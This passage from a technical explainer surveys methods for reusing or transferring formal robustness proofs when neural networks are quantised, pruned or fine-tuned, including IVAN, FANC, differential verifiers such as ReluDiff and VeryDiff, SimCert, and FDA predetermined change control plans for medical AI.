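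Pruning is a guess, and it can add a step. In the two-neuron network, splitting the first neuron raised the bound from −0.5 to 0.5 in one case and left it at −0.5 in the other. The split therefore scores zero, and IVAN would remove it and keep only the split on the second neuron. With the updated weight of 1.1, the remaining split proves the case where the second neuron is inactive, but the other case needs a further split. This takes four bounds in total, one more than plain reuse and one fewer than a fresh start.

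### Why an outdated proof can't cause a wrong verdict

The tree that IVAN passes on lists only neurons and their states, with no weights or bounds. Since a neuron is always either active or inactive, the leaves of any such tree cover every input in the region, whichever network the tree came from. The verifier computes a fresh bound for each leaf on the new network and splits any leaf that it can't settle. If the old tree suits the new network poorly, the check takes longer, but the verifier never accepts a case just because it held on the old network.

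The same procedure also works when an update breaks the property. If the weight on h1 rises to 1.3, as in the previous section's example, the verifier starts from the same three leaves and finds the counterexample at (1, 1). The procedure also remains complete, because the verifier can split each neuron only once along any path and so eventually runs out of neurons to split. This assumes that the verifier is sound and that both networks have the same architecture, since otherwise the neurons named in the tree might not exist in the new network.

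For updates that change only the last layer, Ugare and colleagues proved how large the change can be before the old tree might stop working:

δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η)

The quantity δ limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. LB is the lowest bound on the margin across the leaves. C is the list of numbers that turns the outputs into a margin, such as +1 for the chosen class and −1 for its rival. ‖C‖ is its length as a vector, which is √2 in this example. η is the verifier's estimate of the largest possible length of the vector of values entering the last layer.

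The formula holds because a change of size δ in the weights can move the outputs by at most δ·η, and so the margin by at most ‖C‖·δ·η. As long as this is no more than |LB|, the margin can't fall below zero. In the two-neuron network, LB is 0.5, C is 1, and the vector (h1, h2) has length at most 2, so the limit is 0.25. Raising the weight on h1 by 0.1 is therefore safe. Raising it by 0.25 brings the margin at (1, 1) to exactly zero, so the formula gives the largest possible limit in this example.

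If the change is below the limit, the operator doesn't have to run the verifier, because the arithmetic alone extends the old proof to the new network. But the limit is small for larger layers. For example, a last layer might have 256 inputs between 0 and 1, ten outputs, weights of up to 1 in size, and a proved margin of 0.5. Then η can be as large as 16, which gives a limit of about 0.022. Rounding the layer's 2,560 weights to 16 bits typically produces a total change of about 0.0004, well within the limit, but rounding to 8 bits produces about 0.11, five times the limit. Operators also usually quantise the earlier layers, and then the theorem doesn't apply. In most realistic cases, the operator still has to run the verifier and measure how much the old proof helps.

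### How much time IVAN saves

The main experiment used five image classifiers with between 512 and 9,508 neurons. Two recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and three sort small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. For each network, Ugare and colleagues verified between 56 and 100 local robustness properties after quantisation, once with IVAN and once from scratch. The table gives the ratio of the total times, so 2 means IVAN took half as long.

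| Network | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 |

IVAN was faster in every row, and the gain was always smaller at 8 bits, where rounding changes the weights more. Reusing the old leaves without pruning helped much less at 8 bits, saving 7% to 21% of the time on four networks and slowing the check on the fifth.

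Almost all the savings came from a few hard problems. For the fully connected MNIST network at 16 bits, 86 easy problems took 19 seconds from scratch and 18 seconds with IVAN, because a tree with few nodes has little to prune. Another 12 problems with larger trees took 160 seconds from scratch and 23 with IVAN. The largest speedup on a single problem was a factor of 43, from 76 seconds to under 2.

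IVAN's speedup was larger on ACAS Xu, the set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, at 9.5 times for 16 bits and 3.1 times for 8 bits. These proofs split the input region instead of the neurons and need many cases, averaging 285 nodes per tree at 16 bits. The absolute saving is modest, because problems with nontrivial trees took 305 seconds from scratch and 32 seconds with IVAN. The speedup is therefore largest on networks that an operator could recheck in full within minutes.

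These factors also depend on the verifier IVAN speeds up. For the image classifiers, that verifier used a linear-programming solver and ran on 64 processor cores. The experiments don't show how much a stored tree would speed up a faster verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which may settle many of the same problems with fewer splits.

### Checking the likeliest counterexample first

To prove a property, the verifier has to settle every leaf, but it can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. The order in which it visits the leaves therefore matters when an update has made the property false.

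Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, use the old proof to decide where to look first. Their tool, Olive, ranks the stored cases by how likely each is to contain a counterexample, based partly on how close the case came to violating the property on the old network. In an example on the tool's companion page, *Network and specficiation*, the updated network violates the property. A search from scratch calls the underlying verifier six times, and IVAN calls it three. Olive starts with the case that has the lowest bound and finds the counterexample there.

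That version of Olive is greedy, meaning it always takes the most promising case next. A second version treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, a standard model for balancing options that look good against options that have rarely been tried. This is a safeguard in case the old network's ranking has become misleading.

Zhang and colleagues report that Olive clearly outperforms IVAN on problems that have counterexamples and performs about equally on properties that hold. This difference is expected because a proof has to cover every leaf, regardless of the order. Olive is therefore most useful to an operator who suspects that an update damaged the network, for example after aggressive compression, and wants to reject bad versions quickly.

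### Remembering which combinations are impossible

IVAN needs both networks to have the same neurons, which rules out forms of pruning that remove neurons altogether. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) handles both quantised and pruned networks. It translates the network and the negation of the property into logical formulas, so a solution to the formulas would be a counterexample. When the solver finds that a combination of neuron states allows no solution, MUC-G4 removes the states that weren't needed for that conclusion and stores the rest, which is more compact than storing the tree. The stored states form a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that allows no solution but would allow one if any constraint were removed.

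The two-neuron network illustrates how this shortens a proof. One of its leaves has the first neuron active and the second inactive, with a bound of 0.5 on the margin. The bound is still 0.5 when only the second neuron is fixed as inactive, so the state of the first is redundant. The core "second neuron inactive" therefore excludes a counterexample in every branch where that neuron is inactive, however the verifier arranges the other splits. Such a core can be useful even if pruning has removed some of the neurons in the old tree.

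A core from the old network may not hold for the compressed one, because changing the weights can make a previously impossible combination possible. MUC-G4 therefore rechecks every core on the compressed network and starts a new search wherever one fails. When Li and Li tested quantised versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, every core remained valid in 17% of the proofs, and at least 90% of the cores remained valid in each of the rest. In their tests on small MNIST networks with a fifth of the connections removed, only 47% of the proofs kept at least 80% of their cores, and 17% kept less than 20%.

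MUC-G4 was on average 14.1 times faster than a fresh start on the quantised networks and 9.2 times faster on the pruned ones. In three pruning problems, however, it ran much slower because the old cores were so unhelpful. These averages aren't comparable with IVAN's, because the fresh start used a plain solver that Li and Li built for the purpose, and they acknowledge that the solver's overall performance may be unsatisfactory. The MNIST networks were also tiny, with at most 200 hidden neurons. The survival rates are probably more informative, since they indicate that quantisation preserves the pattern of active and inactive neurons better than pruning does.

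A verifier can carry such facts over without checking them again if the network stays fixed and the new question is narrower, as in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026). If a region contains no counterexample with a certain combination of neuron states, no smaller part of that region contains one either. The same is true if fewer outputs count as violations. The verifier can therefore store these combinations, called conflicts, and apply them to every narrower question about the same network.

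This happens often within a single round of verification. To find the largest distance at which an image keeps its label, a verifier tries one distance after another, and conflicts found at one distance also apply at all smaller distances. On 1,000 MNIST images, reusing conflicts cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds (1.35 times faster) and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185. A second test used 491 problems from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller, where the verifier splits hard regions in half. Reuse cut the average time on these problems from 84 to 44 seconds (1.92 times faster).

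Learned conflicts don't by themselves help with an updated network, because the condition for reusing them fails as soon as the weights change. Conflicts learned on the new version can still shorten its recheck if the operator runs a series of checks, each narrower than the last. They may also help if a check fails and the operator restricts the inputs on which the system may run, since the restricted region lies inside the old one. Drift usually requires a larger region to cover new kinds of input, and a conflict from the smaller region may not hold there.

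### Proof templates

Another form of reuse saves work on layers instead of cases. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced it for answering many questions about one unchanged network. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) extended it to quantised and pruned versions in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, with a tool called FANC. FANC speeds up verifiers that don't split into cases. These verifiers, which are sound but incomplete, pass a region of inputs through the network layer by layer, computing at each layer a set that contains all the values the neurons can take.

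In the example that accompanies FANC, the first input lies between 0 and 0.1 and the second between 0.3 and 0.4. A neuron that computes 5·x1 + 5·x2 then takes values from 1.5 to 2.5. Changing the first weight to 4 gives a range of 1.5 to 2.4, inside the old one, but changing it to 6 gives 1.5 to 2.6, which extends past it. A verifier that stored only the old range couldn't reuse the old proof for the second update.

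FANC therefore stores a wider set, called a template:

1. It takes the values at a middle layer of the old network and expands a box around them for as long as the later layers can be shown to give the right class for the whole box.
2. For each new version of the network, it adjusts the template and confirms that the new later layers also give the right class throughout it.
3. To answer a question about the new version, the verifier computes the values only as far as the middle layer. If they fit inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. If they don't, it continues to the end as usual.

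The second step preserves soundness, as the fresh check of every leaf does in IVAN. It also takes time, so a template is worthwhile only if it can be reused for many questions. Templates therefore suit small-patch attacks. If an attacker can overwrite any 2-by-2 square of a 28-by-28 image, each of the 729 possible positions is a separate question, but all of them concern the same image and the same class.

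On quantised networks, FANC was up to 4.1 times faster than the same verifier without templates, with a median speedup of 1.55 times. On networks with between 10% and 90% of their weights pruned, it was up to 2.8 times faster, with a median of 1.48. FANC proved as many properties as the verifier alone.

### When templates fail

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined why templates sometimes save nothing. They start from a simple model of the cost. If the network has L layers of equal cost, the template sits at layer k, and a share ρ of the questions fit inside it, then the speed-up is

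S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L)

where c is the cost of making and checking templates, as a fraction of the cost of ordinary verification. With seven layers, a template at layer 2 that covers 80% of the questions gives a factor of about 2.3 before that cost. A template at layer 6 gives less than 1.2 even if it covers every question, because only one layer remains to skip. Early templates are therefore the valuable ones, but they are also the hardest to match.

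The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose possible inputs include both negative and positive values, so the verifier can't determine whether they are active. If the values for a question fit inside a template, every neuron that is unstable for the question must also be unstable in the template, so a template that covers many questions must include the unstable neurons of all of them. Suppose each of twenty questions makes ten neurons unstable in a layer of 200. The template needs only ten unstable neurons if they are the same ten for every question, but all 200 if no two questions share any.

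Each unstable neuron makes the verifier overestimate, and the overestimates compound through the later layers. A template with too many unstable neurons is so loose that the verifier can no longer prove the right class for it. Making several narrow templates avoids this but takes longer, which increases c. So if the questions disturb different neurons, neither a few broad templates nor many narrow ones will save time.

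Das and colleagues measured this on twelve networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons. They trained six on MNIST and six on CIFAR-10 with different methods, then asked 1,000 questions about each image, allowing between 1 and 30 randomly chosen pixels to change. Networks trained to be certifiably robust generally matched their templates more often than networks with standard training. In most networks, the share of neurons that stayed stable across the questions predicted well how many questions a template would cover. On CIFAR-10, however, two networks had many stable neurons in their early layers and still matched few templates, so a match requires both agreement about which neurons are stable and compatible ranges of values.

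Their tool FastCert tests whether templates will help before using them. For each image, it tries 200 sample questions and estimates the share that would match at each layer. It then chooses how many templates to use and where to put them, or uses none if no choice looks worthwhile. The team compared FastCert with the earlier practice of always placing one template at layers 2 and 3, in 48 combinations of network and verification method. FastCert was faster in 46 of them, and 1.13 times faster on average.

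That average compares FastCert with earlier template reuse, not with ordinary verification, so it understates what templates can do in a good case. On one MNIST network, FastCert was 2.1 times as fast as ordinary verification. Its more practical advantage is that it loses less time when templates don't help. In those cases, the fixed policy made verification 10.1% slower on average, and FastCert made it 1.6% slower.

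The study varied the questions and kept each network fixed, so it doesn't measure how well templates work after an update. But the argument about unstable neurons should also apply to updated networks. If a neuron was stable in the template and an update makes it unstable, its new values can't fit the template. A larger update will tend to make more of these neurons unstable.

### How small the change has to be

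Ugare and colleagues tested the limit directly for IVAN by randomly perturbing all the weights of their five image classifiers. The table again gives the speed-up over checking from scratch, so a value below 1 means reusing the old proof slowed the check down.

| Network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
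| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 2%, reusing the old proof helped verify every network. At 5%, it made little difference for three networks and nearly doubled the verification time for one. At 10%, it hindered verification for four of the five, because the updated network needed a different tree and the verifier spent its time on splits that no longer helped.

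Quantisation to 16 bits is easily a small enough change for reusing the proof to save time. Quantisation to 8 bits probably is too, with gains close to those for a 2% perturbation, although reuse saved only a fifth of the time on the deep CIFAR-10 network. Reuse is doubtful for 4-bit formats, because their steps are about 18 times as large as those of 8-bit formats and the gains had already fallen sharply between 16 and 8 bits. For pruning, the benefit depends on what is removed. FANC still saved time on networks that had lost a large share of their weights, but MUC-G4 lost more than four-fifths of its cores in about one in six pruning problems.

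The evidence is thinnest for fine-tuning, the usual response to drift. Ugare and colleagues name it as a reason for building IVAN and suggest that it changes a network less than a 2% perturbation of every weight would, but they didn't test a fine-tuned network. A light correction to the last layer may well stay within that range, but retraining on months of new data may not. After such retraining, the operator will also want robustness proofs for images from the new source, for which there is no old proof to reuse.

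An operator who is unsure can try reusing the old proof, because a poor match only wastes time. In the worst row of the table, IVAN took about 1.75 times as long as a fresh start, and running both at once on separate machines would avoid even that delay. For image classifiers, reuse typically makes verification one and a half to three times faster, which can turn an overnight check into one that takes a few hours and occasionally settles a problem that would have timed out. At 8 bits, for example, IVAN solved four more of the 96 problems for the convolutional MNIST network than the fresh start did. A speedup of that size doesn't make proofs possible for networks that no verifier could already handle.

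## Proving that the new model stays close to the old one

Tools such as IVAN shorten the second proof, but the operator still has to run a verifier on the new network for each property. These runs may be unnecessary if the update barely changed the outputs. The operator proves once that the two networks' outputs differ by less than some amount, and every old certificate with enough spare margin then holds for the new network too. The spare margin is the lowest margin that the old proof guarantees anywhere in its region.

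### The 2τ rule

Let f be the old network and g the new one. For each input, f gives the chosen class c a score f_c and a rival class r a score f_r, and g gives them g_c and g_r. Suppose that no output differs by more than τ anywhere in the region. In the worst case, the update lowers the chosen class by τ and raises the rival by τ:

g_c − g_r ≥ (f_c − τ) − (f_r + τ) = (f_c − f_r) − 2τ

If each output changes by at most τ, the margin between two classes changes by at most 2τ. So if the old proof guarantees a margin above 2τ throughout the region, the new network gives every input in the region the same label as the old network did. With a proved margin of 0.5, for example, each output can change by anything less than 0.25 without changing the label.

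Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, prove this rule for pruned networks, but in the opposite direction. They verify the smaller pruned network and transfer the result to the original, because they want to use Ising machines, special-purpose hardware that searches over a limited number of binary variables. The original is robust over a region if the pruned network's lowest margin there is above 2τ, and not robust if that margin is −2τ or less. The theorem doesn't cover values in between. The gap between two networks is the same in both directions, so the arithmetic also works from the original to the pruned network, which is the direction an operator needs after compression.

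The rule requires a margin that verifiers often don't compute precisely. Branch and bound stops on a case as soon as its bound rises above zero, so a proof may guarantee a margin of 0.001 where the true minimum is 0.5. An operator who expects to compress the network later can set the verifier to prove a larger margin at the start, such as 0.2. The first proof then takes longer, and it may fail for some inputs where the original property holds.

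### Signed and absolute differences

The two-weight network that lost its certificate to rounding shows how much depends on the way the difference is measured. Its margin was 2.7·x1 − 1.8·x2 − 0.4, with both inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, and the spare margin was 0.05. Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.25 instead of the nearest 0.5 gives 2.75 and −1.75, and the new margin is

g(x) = 2.75·x1 − 1.75·x2 − 0.4

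The difference g − f is 0.05·x1 + 0.05·x2, which lies between 0.09 and 0.11 over the square. An operator who records only its absolute size learns that the margin may move by as much as 0.11. That is more than the spare 0.05, so the crude rule refuses to transfer the certificate. (The example bounds the margin itself instead of the two scores, so the factor of 2 isn't needed.)

Taking the sign of the difference into account changes the result. The difference is at least +0.09 everywhere, so the new margin is at least 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14 and the certificate still holds. The new margin's exact minimum is 0.15. The bound is slightly lower because the old margin and the difference reach their minimums at different points, (0.9, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9) respectively.

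For the coarser grid, the signed difference lies between −0.44 and −0.36. The guaranteed margin is then −0.39, so the signed rule correctly does not allow the transfer.

Measuring each output separately can also make a harmless change look unsafe. If an update raises every score by 5, then τ is 5 and the 2τ rule rejects almost any certificate, even though no margin has changed. Bounding the signed change in margin avoids both problems.

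### Following the difference layer by layer

In a real network, finding the difference is itself a verification problem. The obvious method, bounding each network's output separately and subtracting, can overestimate the difference because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Their separate ranges are −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, and subtracting these gives −4.1 to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

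Their tool, ReluDiff, introduced a method called differential verification, which pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and tracks the difference between them from the first layer on. Suppose a neuron has the value h in the old network and h′ in the new one, and the next connection has weights w and w′. The difference that this connection passes on is

w′·h′ − w·h = w′·(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)·h

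The first term is the difference from earlier layers, scaled by the new weight. The second is the difference added by this layer's own weight change. If the weight has hardly changed, the second term is small relative to h.

In the paper's example, a neuron computes 1.9·x1 − 2.1·x2, and rounding the weights to whole numbers changes this to 2·x1 − 2·x2. The difference is 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1 when x1 is between 4 and 6 and x2 is between 1 and 5. The ReLU then leaves this difference unchanged if the neuron is active in both networks and makes it zero if the neuron is inactive in both. Either state is possible here, so ReluDiff has to allow for any difference from 0 to 1.1. At the output, ReluDiff bounds the difference between −0.53 and 6.81, whereas analyzing the two networks separately gives −25.76 to 22.93.

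Paulsen and colleagues also gave several tools two identical copies of one network and asked each tool to prove that the copies agree. ReluDiff did so in less than a second, while ReluVal, which analyses one network at a time, timed out after several hours. On 842 differential properties of quantised and otherwise modified networks, ReluDiff proved 745, and no other tool in the comparison proved more than 413.

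ReluDiff loses precision at neurons that may be active or inactive. There it often has to replace a formula in the inputs, such as 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2, with fixed lower and upper bounds, so later layers can no longer cancel matching terms. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) keeps more of the formula by using sloping bounds instead of flat ones. It also gives some hidden neurons' differences their own symbols, so that errors from one neuron can partly cancel in later layers. The table shows the effect on a small network with two hidden layers, after rounding its weights to whole numbers.

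| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Bound each network separately, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping bounds only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping bounds and extra symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

*DiffRNN* (2020) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

All these bounds loosen with depth, because each layer multiplies the difference it receives and adds new error. If each layer can double the incoming difference and add 0.001, the bound is 0.031 after five layers and 1.023 after ten. A bound of 1.023 would use up the margin of most certificates. The true difference may be far smaller, since errors in a real network often cancel, but the bound can only account for cancellation that the verifier can prove.

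### Rounding the activations as well

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff can handle a network whose weights are rounded but whose activations, the values that pass between layers, remain ordinary decimal numbers. Chips that save the most energy compute entirely in integers, so they round the activations too. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) presents a tool for this case. In its small example, the largest error over the region is 0.067 when both weights and activations are rounded, but 0.044 when only the weights are, so a bound on weight rounding alone would miss about a third of the error.

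Integer formats also have a largest value, and the chip cuts off anything above it. This cut-off gives a quantised neuron six possible patterns of behaviour instead of an ordinary ReLU neuron's three, so QEBVerif has to handle 18 combinations per pair of neurons instead of 9. It first bounds the difference between the two networks layer by layer. If the bound is too loose, it translates both networks into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes this to an exact solver. Together, the two steps are sound and complete. The tests used 4- to 10-bit networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, which is small by the standards of deployed image classifiers.

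For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds the error only in the score of the class that the old network predicts. This isn't enough for the 2τ rule, because the update might leave that score unchanged and raise another class's score. To transfer a robustness certificate, the operator also needs bounds on the error in the other classes' scores, or a bound on the margin.

Newer tools use zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a fixed centre plus a weighted sum of error terms, each between −1 and 1. If two neurons share an error term, it partly cancels when one neuron's value is subtracted from the other's. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) applies this to quantisation and needs only one extra error term to cover both the rounding and the cut-off of a value. It analyses the original and quantised networks separately instead of pairing their neurons.

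In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) use three zonotopes, one for each network and a third for the difference between them. They tested whether their tool, VeryDiff, could prove that a pruned network's outputs stay within a set distance of the original's. Some of the pruned networks had also been trained further. On ACAS Xu networks, VeryDiff proved 150 cases and the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved 121. On classifiers of handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved 352 and α,β-CROWN proved 175. But α,β-CROWN was better at finding inputs where the digit classifiers differ too much, succeeding in 110 cases to VeryDiff's 62, so an operator who suspects a bad update has reason to run both.

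Proving that two networks are close is still hard in general. Finding an input where two ReLU networks differ by more than a given amount is NP-complete, the same worst-case difficulty as finding a counterexample in one network. Differential verifiers are faster only because a network and its compressed version have similar weights, and Teuber and colleagues note that larger weight changes can reduce this speed advantage.

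### Same score or same label

Operators of a classifier usually care less about the scores than about the label, so they may want to prove directly that both networks choose the same class for every input in a region. This property is called Top-1 equivalence. VeryDiff was slower at proving it when it tracked the difference between the networks than when it didn't, and the 2τ rule explains why. A large region usually contains inputs on which the old network's margin is close to zero. Even a tiny difference might flip the label there, and no useful bound on the difference can rule that out.

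Teuber and colleagues therefore ask for the same label only where the old network is confident. A classifier's confidence usually comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the confidence in the chosen class is at least δ, its score exceeds every rival's by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

When a classifier's softmax confidence is 90%, its top score exceeds every other score by at least about 2.2. At 99%, this margin is at least about 4.6. If no score differs by more than 1 between the old and new networks, the margin changes by at most 2, so the new network agrees with the old one wherever the old one is at least 90% confident. This guarantee doesn't need a separate robustness proof for each image, and it can cover a large part of the input space instead of small boxes around known examples.

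The team tried this on networks that sort particle jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks have to run in real time, which is a strong reason to prune them. VeryDiff proved 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the cases that both proved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster. Some guarantees are still very weak, because for three of the networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the old network's confidence was at least 99.99999%.

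### Guarantees for most inputs

A worst-case bound fails if the outputs differ too much on even one input, however rare. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, replace "every input" with "at least a share γ of the inputs". SimCert works in three steps:

1. It follows both networks layer by layer, as NeuroDiff does, and obtains two linear functions of the input that enclose the output difference.
2. It computes the mean and variance of these functions, assuming that the inputs vary independently within their ranges.
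3. It uses a probability inequality to bound how often the difference exceeds the allowed amount ε.

When pruning removes a neuron, SimCert replaces it with a dummy neuron that outputs zero, so the layers still line up.

The main novelty is the inequality in the third step. An earlier framework for single networks, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only how wide a variable's range is. SimCert uses Bernstein's, which also considers the variance. If a variable has variance σ² and never strays more than M from its mean, Bernstein's inequality limits the chance that it exceeds the mean by t or more to

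exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

A compressed network usually stays close to the original, so the variance of the difference is small and the bound is tighter.

The paper's example with one input variable suggests that these bounds are still very loose. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference is acceptable for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6%. But with only one variable, the share is easy to calculate directly from the same two linear functions, and it is at least 77.8%. The direct calculation is much harder with hundreds of variables, which is the reason for using an inequality.

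Li, Song and Li tested the method on a CIFAR-10 photo classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons. They pruned the classifier by different amounts and let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary. The table shows how much those pixels can change before the guarantee fails, where 1 is the full brightness range.

| Pruned | Allowed difference | Every input (NeuroDiff) | 99.99% of inputs (Hoeffding) | 99.99% of inputs (SimCert) |
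|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Letting the guarantee exclude one input in ten thousand enlarged the radius by 9% to 20%. The rows can't be compared with each other because the team allowed a larger difference for heavier pruning. Depth mattered more in a separate test on digit classifiers, where the radius at the same 99.99% level was 0.032 for a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.017 for one with four.

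Whether the gain is worth the exception depends on who chooses the inputs. SimCert measures the excluded 0.01% by volume, as if every combination of pixel values were equally likely. Real images may fall into it more often, and an attacker will look for it. The 2τ rule still applies to the other inputs. If the old margin is above 2τ throughout the region and the outputs stay within τ on 99.99% of it, the new network gives the right label on at least 99.99% of the region. This guarantee is statistical, so it is weaker than the proof the operator started with.

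### Updates that should change the outputs

Keeping the new network close to the old one preserves the old one's mistakes along with its certified behaviour. Teuber and colleagues say that they treat the old network, including its confidence, as trustworthy. If the old network confidently calls a tumour harmless, a close copy will probably do the same. Under the 2τ rule, correcting an input on which the wrong class leads by a margin of 3 requires an update that moves at least one score by 1.5 or more. Requiring a τ below 1.5 therefore rules out the correction.

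This matters little for quantisation and pruning, but a great deal for fine-tuning in response to drift, because after concept shift a new network that stays close to the old one on the affected inputs will get those inputs wrong.

Under covariate shift, the network can change more, because the operator can require closeness only where the old certificates apply. A hospital that fine-tunes its network for a new mammography machine can require the outputs to stay within τ in the boxes around the old machine's images and let them change freely elsewhere. The old certificates then remain valid, but the new machine's images still need their own. Fine-tuning also changes weights throughout the network, and a differential verifier may not be able to show that these changes cancel out in the old boxes. VeryDiff's results for networks that were pruned and then trained further are encouraging, but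 those networks were retrained on the old task, not a new one.

### Confining later training to a box of weights

Weight-interval methods keep the old property true without requiring the outputs to stay close. They come from continual learning, in which one network learns a series of tasks and training on a later task tends to damage what it learned before. The methods prevent this by giving every weight a permitted range. The developer chooses the ranges so that any combination of weights within them gives a network that is acceptable on the old task.

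The two-weight network has such a box. If each weight may move by up to r in either direction, the lowest margin over the square is 0.05 − 2r, so any r below 0.025 is safe. This symmetric box excludes the weights from the 0.25 grid, 2.75 and −1.75, although they are safe too. A better box allows movement only in the directions that don't lower the margin, with the first weight between 2.7 and 3.0 and the second between −1.8 and −1.5. The lowest margin in that box is still 0.05. The box includes the weights from the 0.25 grid and excludes 2.5 and −2.0, which broke the property.

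Outputs can change a lot inside this box. At the input (1.1, 0.9), the margin can rise by 0.6, from 0.95 to 1.55, and the certificate still holds. The 2τ rule would have rejected that update because it had only 0.05 to spare.

For a larger network, the developer computes the worst case with interval arithmetic, using a range for every weight and every neuron. During later training, the developer moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit. After the second task, the developer chooses a smaller set of weight ranges inside the first, in which performance on both tasks is acceptable, and repeats this after each later task. Because each set of ranges lies inside the previous one, the guarantees for all earlier tasks remain valid.

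The bounds in this calculation loosen with depth even faster than those for a fixed network, because the weights are uncertain too. The boxes are therefore likely to be small in deep networks, and each new task leaves less room for the next. If the developer calculated bounds only for the old training examples, the guarantee covers the network's answers on those examples but not on the inputs around them. To preserve a robustness certificate, the bounds have to cover every combination of inputs in the certified region and weights in the box.

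Once the box exists, the operator only has to compare each updated weight with its two limits. An update outside the box may still be safe, as 2.75 and −1.75 were for the symmetric box, but the operator then needs another proof.

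## Approving the permitted changes in advance

The methods described so far start when there is an update to check. Picardi and colleagues have experts trace the effects of a proposed change, and a differential verifier needs both the old and the new network. Some regulators let manufacturers get approval for expected changes before release. The manufacturer lists the changes and the test each must pass, and the regulator reviews the list and the tests along with the product. The manufacturer can then release any listed change that passes its test, and it applies again only for changes outside the list.

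Without such an arrangement, a US medical device manufacturer must generally file a new application when a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic network could easily have such an effect, so a company that retrained every few months would be applying almost continuously.

### The three parts of a US plan

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, calls the list and its tests a predetermined change control plan. The agency proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the current edition (August 2025) keeps them. The guidance is not binding, but by statute a change made under an authorised plan needs no new application.

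The description of modifications lists the planned changes. For each one, the manufacturer states whether a person or the software itself will install it, whether it will go to every device or vary from hospital to hospital, and how often to expect it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These can include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and running on different hardware or an updated operating system. A plan can also cover retraining for a particular group of patients if the device was already meant for them. A manufacturer that expects to quantise its network would also have to list that change.

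In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will carry out each change. The protocol covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and installation, and it sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a version fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

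The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself. It also covers how the changes affect one another and how all of them together affect the device.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show where a plan stops applying.

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin of the original | Claiming that the retrained network can also predict instability before it begins |
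| Skin-lesion software | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the listed specification | Using images from a thermographic camera |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for a subgroup of patients, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The FDA authorises a change together with its test, as the ventilator example shows. The manufacturer made a listed change but couldn't use the planned method for deciding which answers were correct, so the authorisation no longer applied. The monitor example shows that even an improvement can fall outside a plan. Selling a device that departs from its plan can be an offence, because such a device generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law.

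The FDA will also consider plans under which the software updates itself, even continuously, and it suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on those updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out, however, that a plan does not allow manufacturers to let the model learn autonomously, or to replace it, without restriction.

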